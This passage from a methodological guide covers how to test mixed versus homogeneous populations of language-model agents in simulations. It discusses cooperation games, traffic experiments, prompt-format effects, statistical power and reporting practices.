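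This is about what chance would produce. If each car's bias were a coin flip in every run, we would expect one or two cars to keep the same direction in all five, with a 24% chance that none did. It is also unsurprising because only a car's number and starting place stayed the same between runs. The population was homogeneous by the definitions used here. Small random differences between decisions pushed cars into different traffic conditions, which then led them to behave differently.

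Qi and Guan tried to rule out differences between drivers as a cause of the waves by giving rule-based cars different following distances. Traffic remained smooth, but this control changed the average following distance as well as the spread. In the baseline, every car aimed to stay 0.3 seconds behind the car ahead, while in the control the targets ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds and averaged 0.5. The average minimum distance also rose. Longer gaps may have made traffic more stable and hidden any effect of variety. A better test would compare these varied cars with a fleet in which every car used their average settings.

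To find out whether a group of agents contains lasting types, a tester can put the same agents into several new runs with different partners and positions. If an agent's behaviour in one run does not predict its behaviour in another, the differences between agents were temporary. The tester can also swap two agents' prompts while leaving everything else in place. If the behaviour moves with the prompt, it comes from the prompt rather than the position.

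### Populations with the same average

After measuring how each agent responds, the tester builds populations that have the same average but differ in spread or in the types of agent they contain. A useful set includes a homogeneous population, a mildly varied one and one made up of extremes.

When agents are conditional cooperators, the tester should match their average response at every level of partner cooperation, not only their overall cooperation rate. Even then, the populations may not be equivalent. Suppose agents play in groups of four, and every agent in a homogeneous population cooperates with a probability equal to the share of its partners who cooperated in the previous round. In a mixed population, a third of the agents cooperate if at least one partner did, a third need at least two, and a third need all three. In both populations, an average of one third of agents cooperate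 after one partner did, two thirds after two did, and all of them after three did.

Suppose a group cooperates fully until one randomly chosen agent defects once by mistake. The table shows where the group ends up, assuming the mixed groups are drawn at random from a large population.

| Eventual cooperation in the group | Homogeneous population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 75% | 59% |
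| Three agents | never | 15% |
| Two agents | never | 4% |
| Nobody | 25% | 22% |

On average, 3.0 agents end up cooperating in the homogeneous groups and 2.9 in the mixed ones, but the mixed groups are less likely to recover fully. If the task requires all four agents, the lower chance of full recovery matters far more than the small gap in average cooperation.

### Design choices that look like composition effects

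The populations should also have the same model, information and group size. If mixed groups combine two models and homogeneous groups use only one, the tester cannot separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the added model. If agents in one population see ten past rounds and those in the other see five, their response rules may differ even though their prompts match.

Prompt formatting can matter as much as any of these. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, without changing its meaning.

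With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A tester who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that format hardly matters.

Differences in prompt format could produce a false composition effect. A tester might describe a homogeneous population in one paragraph but use bulleted lists for a mixed population, because lists make it easier to change individual traits. If the mixed population cooperates less, the lists could be the reason. To check, the tester can run both populations in each format. A real composition effect should have the same direction and a similar size in both formats.

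Other choices had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while changing how the prompt presented past rounds made little difference. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network. Ye and colleagues kept the number of connections at each position the same and changed which agents held the best-connected positions. As in Qiu's networks, this affected the outcome. When supporters of regulation held those positions, 76% of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 69% when opponents did.

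The researchers recommend deciding in advance which design choices to vary and what would count as the same result. They distinguish changes in the situation, such as who is connected to whom, from changes in presentation, such as formatting. If an effect of the population's composition depends on the network, the tester should limit the claim to that kind of network, but an effect that depends on formatting, such as bullet points, is not good evidence about composition.

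### How many runs

A tester also needs enough independent runs to distinguish a real difference from luck. Suppose a homogeneous population reaches its target in 65% of runs and a mixed one in 80%. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs needed for each population is about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

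The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 65% and 80%, p̄ is 0.725 and the formula gives about 138 runs for each population, or 276 in total.

Smaller differences require far more runs. Detecting a difference between 65% and 70% takes about 1,380 runs for each population. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, which was enough to detect their gap of 76 points. With that many runs, a test would detect a difference between 65% and 80% only about a quarter of the time.

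These calculations count a run as one new population that interacts separately from all the others. Agents within a run are not independent because they react to each other, and rounds are not independent because agents remember what happened. If a run contains m rounds and the outcomes of any two rounds have correlation ρ, then R runs provide about as much information as

R·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rounds. Fourteen runs of 20 rounds produce 280 outcomes, which might seem enough. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 27 independent outcomes. If the same groups always succeed and the others always fail, the correlation is 1 and the 280 outcomes are worth only 14. Drawing many groups from the same few agents creates a similar problem, because every group depends on that one selection.

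Running a simulation enough times can take months. Qi and Guan estimate that one run of their full traffic simulation takes 13,200 model calls and 10 to 15 hours, so 276 runs, one after another, would take between 115 and 173 days. Testers can reduce the time and the number of model calls by having models write strategies in advance, or by measuring response probabilities once and simulating from them, but they then need to check some results against live agents.

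### Changing the size, environment and matching

An effect that appears in one setting may disappear or reverse in another, so the last step is to repeat the comparison while changing group size, the environment and how agents are matched into groups, ideally one at a time.

A tester who varies group size has to decide what else to hold constant. If a task needs two contributors in a group of four, a group of 40 could still need two, or it could need half its members. In a public goods game, the tester also has to decide whether the multiplier should grow with the group.

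Qi and Guan's experiments show how strongly the environment can affect the outcome. They replaced different numbers of rule-based cars with cars driven by the language model, and varied the total number of cars on the road. With 22 cars, about five language-model drivers were enough to cause congestion. With 18 cars it took about nine, and with 14 it took about 11. With ten cars, traffic kept flowing even when the language model drove all of them, so a test with only ten cars would have missed the problem. These experiments changed the average disposition as well as the composition.

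To vary matching, the tester can compare groups drawn at random with groups that contain a fixed number of each type. The tester can also compare groups that stay together with groups that change after every round. These comparisons show whether an apparent benefit of a mixed population depends on someone arranging the groups, as it did in several earlier examples.

### What to report

Averaging results across runs hides most of what these tests can show. In the traffic study, five of the 11 runs with five language-model drivers kept flowing and six became congested, with no average speeds in between. The average speed across all 11 runs therefore matches none of them. A tester who did only three runs would have seen just one of the two outcomes about a quarter of the time.

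A report on a mixed population should include the following information.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The share of each type, in the whole population and in each group | Random groups can have very different mixes even if the population's shares are fixed |
| Each type's response rule | Agents with the same cooperation rate can respond differently to a free rider |
| Each type's payoff with every combination of partners | It shows which types users are likely to copy and which combinations do harm |
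| The full distribution of outcomes, including the worst cases | Two populations with the same average can have very different risks of failure |
| Inequality between agents | A high total payoff can go mostly to a few agents |
| The effect of replacing one agent with another type | It shows how much one agent can change the outcome |

The effect of replacing one agent depends on who else is in the group, so experimenters should report it separately for each starting mix. If a task needs at least two contributors, replacing a constant cooperator with a constant defector makes no difference in a group with three cooperators but causes failure in a group with only two. If there are equal numbers of both groups, the replacement lowers the success rate by an average of 50 percentage points, but the drop is zero in the first kind of group and 100 points in the second.
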